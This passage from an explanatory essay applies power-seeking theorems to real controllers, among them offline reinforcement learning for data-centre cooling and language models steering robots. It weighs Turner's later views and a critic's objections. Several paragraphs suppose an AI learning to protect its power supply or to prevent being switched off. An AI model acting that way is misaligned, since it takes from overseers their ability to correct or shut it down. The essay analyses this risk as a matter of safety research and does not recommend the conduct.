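Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a trained controller to run air-cooling units in a large working data centre. During 2,000 hours of testing, it saved 14 to 21 percent of the energy. Deployments like this are still less common than new algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that evidence from real use has not kept pace with the sophistication of the methods.

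Offline reinforcement learning uses records of past operation instead of experimenting on the equipment, which avoids the risk of overheating the computers during training. It also limits what the learner can find out. If the operators always kept a room between 18 and 27 °C, the records contain no direct evidence about what happens at 40 °C. A policy trained on these records could learn to save energy by changing the cooling, but if the operators never cut the controller's power, it would have nothing from which to learn that protecting its power supply helps.

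### Language models as controllers

A general-purpose language model can control a machine without special training for each task, because people can tell it what to do in words. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of this on a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, loading a dishwasher and watering plants. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

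The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It was perfect on the toy piano, on an abacus and at fitting parts onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 episodes across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

These models are retargetable in a way that the plasma controllers are not. The same GPT-6.2 Astra will add numbers on an abacus or play a tune, depending on the instruction. Skill still limits retargetability, as it did for DQN. When told to do the laundry, these models did not get the washing machine loaded, so the instruction made no difference to that outcome.

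A language model can control a robot through a simpler controller. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already been trained. In such a system, the trained controller moves the joints by a fixed rule, while the language model decides where the robot should go. The theorems could apply to the language model's choice of destination, even though they add nothing to what we know about the rule for the joints.

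Freezing the language model's parameters doesn't prevent this, because an instruction can supply the rewards, as an input did for the stored table of the four-state room. Someone could tell a language model that 18 °C earns three points per hour, 20 °C two, 22 °C one and Off none, and ask it to earn as many points as possible. If the model correctly followed all 24 versions of this instruction, it would keep the power on in 18.

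People normally ask a heating system for a temperature rather than giving it instructions like that, so for the count, the language model is equivalent to a thermostat with a dial.

But a language model also has general knowledge about plugs, power cuts and people. If instructed to keep a room at 20 °C, it could work out that a secure power supply would help, as the planner did when it compared a value of 99 with one of 50. To find out whether a particular model would act on this, someone has to test it where it can affect its power supply. The robot test did not measure this, since its tasks concern whether the robot has moved objects or reached places.

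### Turner's later view

Turner and Tadepalli expect retargetability to become dangerous as training improves. They speculate that a highly capable agent may use its own model of the world to pursue goals it represents internally, and that different reward functions would give it different goals. They compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change their priorities. If they are right, then for most settings of the reward function, advanced reinforcement learning will train policies that tend to seek power.

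In an online discussion of the original theorems, a critic told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The critic argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and would be more like a cheat sheet than a skill because it would already contain the right answer for every situation. The critic thought that a neural network starting from random settings and trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never develop goals. Even if it did, the set of goals that networks can learn might be very different from the set of all reward functions.

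Turner first defended the theorems as a simplified starting point. He argued that if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to see it too. This defence requires an agent that has a goal and can work out what would help achieve it, though the agent need not be optimal.

Turner later wrote that the critic had been "very right" about optimal policies and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. Turner did not give up the theorems but now thinks they are informative about agents that plan using internal goals, not about the optimal policy for a training reward. Turner also prefers the later work on retargetability, partly because it does not assume optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward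 in new situations.

This change makes the theorems less relevant to the trained regulators described here. The actor that Subbotin and colleagues installed at DIII-D turns measurements into coil commands with a few matrix operations. It does not search through possible futures, and it controls only the coils. Its training reward favoured a particular plasma shape, but that alone is no reason to think the network contains a goal it could pursue by other means.

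A language model that writes out and compares plans before moving a robot is a better candidate for power-seeking. Its plans can include what happens if someone switches the robot off, and it may know ways to prevent this. Whether it would use them depends on the goals it acts on, including any it learned in training that its instructions do not mention. Krakovna and Kramar's count would help predict whether it would prevent shutdown only if training chose those goals at random in roughly the way they assume.
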